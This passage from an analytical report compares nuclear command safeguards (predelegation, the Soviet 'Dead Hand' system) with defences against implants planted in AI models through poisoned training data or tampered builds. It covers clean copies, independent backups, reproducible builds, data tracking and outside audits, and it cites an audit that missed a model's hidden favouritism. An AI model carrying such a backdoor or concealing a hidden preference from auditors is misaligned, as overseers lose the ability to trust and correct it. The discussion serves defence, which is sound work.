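Schneider supports the hypotheses in her table with network theory and public descriptions of nuclear forces, but she doesn't test them against data on how real command networks have performed. More nodes also offer less protection against corrupted data, the danger that worries her most, because operators may find a complicated network harder to trust.

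### Giving commanders authority in advance

Predelegation removes much of the reward for cutting a rival's command links, because commanders who lose contact with their leaders can still retaliate. It does not protect against an implant in the missiles themselves.

For decades, the United States gave some military commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. In May 1957, President Dwight Eisenhower authorised the armed forces to use them in specified circumstances when there was no time to reach the president. Feaver and Geers report in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that Eisenhower wrote parts of the instructions himself and wanted every commander briefed so that they all understood them the same way. Up to seven senior commanders held such authority at various times between his presidency and Gerald Ford's. By 1968, one plan called for a full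 nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president had been killed or could not be found. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended letting commanders respond to only one of the two countries.

The government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of these arrangements in 1976. Whether any remain is not public.

The case for predelegation is that it is simple and nearly free, whereas a communications network that could survive every attack would be extremely expensive, if anyone could build it. The president can make the instructions as narrow as he likes and take back control once communications return. Feaver and Geers also think it rests on firmer legal ground than automatically passing command to the next-ranking officer.

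The main objection is that a commander with this authority must have everything needed to launch, including any codes, so he could make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone below him. Commanders may also interpret their authority broadly. In 1957, General Curtis LeMay, who led America's nuclear bombers, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. That would have been a first strike, which the president might not have wanted.

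The danger grows with the number of people involved. If each of seven commanders had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of misusing the authority to order a launch, the total risk would be about 0.07% a year. With 200 junior officers it would be about 2%. Acton fears that cyber threats will push states towards giving more officers this authority, because most of the officers who can order a launch without electronic communications are junior.

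Keeping predelegation secret also limits its benefit, because an attacker that doesn't know about it may still expect its implant to prevent retaliation. Some of the wargame teams planned to announce their predelegation for this reason. Feaver and Geers note that it is hard to decide how much to disclose, because some disclosure helps deterrence but too much helps an enemy work out how to defeat the system.

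### Retaliating automatically

A machine could retaliate even if no commander survived to give the order. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a Soviet system that came close to this, called Perimeter or "Dead Hand". Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it checked for a working link to the leadership. If there was no link, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

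An implant that cut the link would not have activated this system, because it also required an explosion. This requirement made an accidental launch less likely. But an attacker could have tried to put an implant in the sensors so that they never reported an explosion. The Soviet leaders would then have trusted a backup that didn't work, so the original problem would have remained.

Some American writers have proposed a similar system using AI, arguing that newer weapons leave less time to respond. The usual counterexample is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a computer error. A fully automatic system would have no person to make that judgment and few real examples of nuclear attacks to learn from.

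Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automating launches, but they worry that states might do so anyway to make their threats more believable. They tested whether automation has this effect by presenting British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public with a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO not to help. They found some evidence that a threat to launch automatically was more credible or effective than an equally explicit threat that left the decision to people, but the results were inconsistent across the three groups. The public, though not the politicians, also thought automation made an accident more likely. Because the scenario was about coercion during an invasion, the study provides little evidence on whether automation would discourage a rival from using an implant.

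### Safeguards for AI systems

The same remedies have counterparts for AI models, though many exist only in part.

| Safeguard | In use in 2026 | Proposed, or not publicly confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Protected clean copies | Developers save versions during training and can sign files so that users notice a swap | Military copies that no single person or AI agent can alter |
| Differently built backups | Some businesses can switch between companies' models | Backup models with separate data, chips and staff |
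| Reproducible builds | Several open-source software projects | Repeating all or part of a large model's training to check it |
| Tracked training data | EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary | A record linking every document to each version trained on it |
| Outside audits | Government institutes and private groups test some models, mostly for dangerous abilities | Routine searches for implants, with access to weights and training data |

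A clean copy is cheap to store, but the target has to know that it predates any poisoning. Detailed records of the training data would help, because investigators who found a poisoned document could look up when it entered the data and restore a version from before that date. Such records would be expensive to keep for a model trained on much of the public web, and they would not show which documents were poisoned.

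A backup built by another team protects against a flaw in the main system only if the backup doesn't have the same flaw. In the 1980s, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. AI models from different companies may have a similar problem, because they learn from many of the same web pages. An independent backup would need its own training data, and might perform worse than the main model.

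Reproducible builds protect the step that turns source code into a finished program. Several people carry out this step independently and check that their results match exactly. The comparison can expose tampering during the build, the method used in the SolarWinds attack, but it would miss a harmful change in the source code because that change would appear in every copy.

Large AI models are harder to check this way. Small differences in how thousands of chips order their calculations can change the result, and repeating the whole training run would roughly double its cost. Researchers have proposed repeating only a random sample of it. Suppose a developer divides training into 1,000 segments and an inspector repeats 50 chosen at random. The inspector has about a 93% chance of hitting at least one tampered segment if an attacker tampered with 50, but only a 5% chance if the attacker tampered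 with one. Even a perfect repetition of the whole run would miss an implant that came from poisoned training data, because the same data would produce the same implant.

Outside auditors can look for implants that the developer missed or planted itself. Their tests may still fail, as Lamerton and Roger's did when the auditor didn't know whom the model secretly favoured. A thorough audit would require access to the weights and the training data, so each auditor would be another person who could steal the model or tamper with it.
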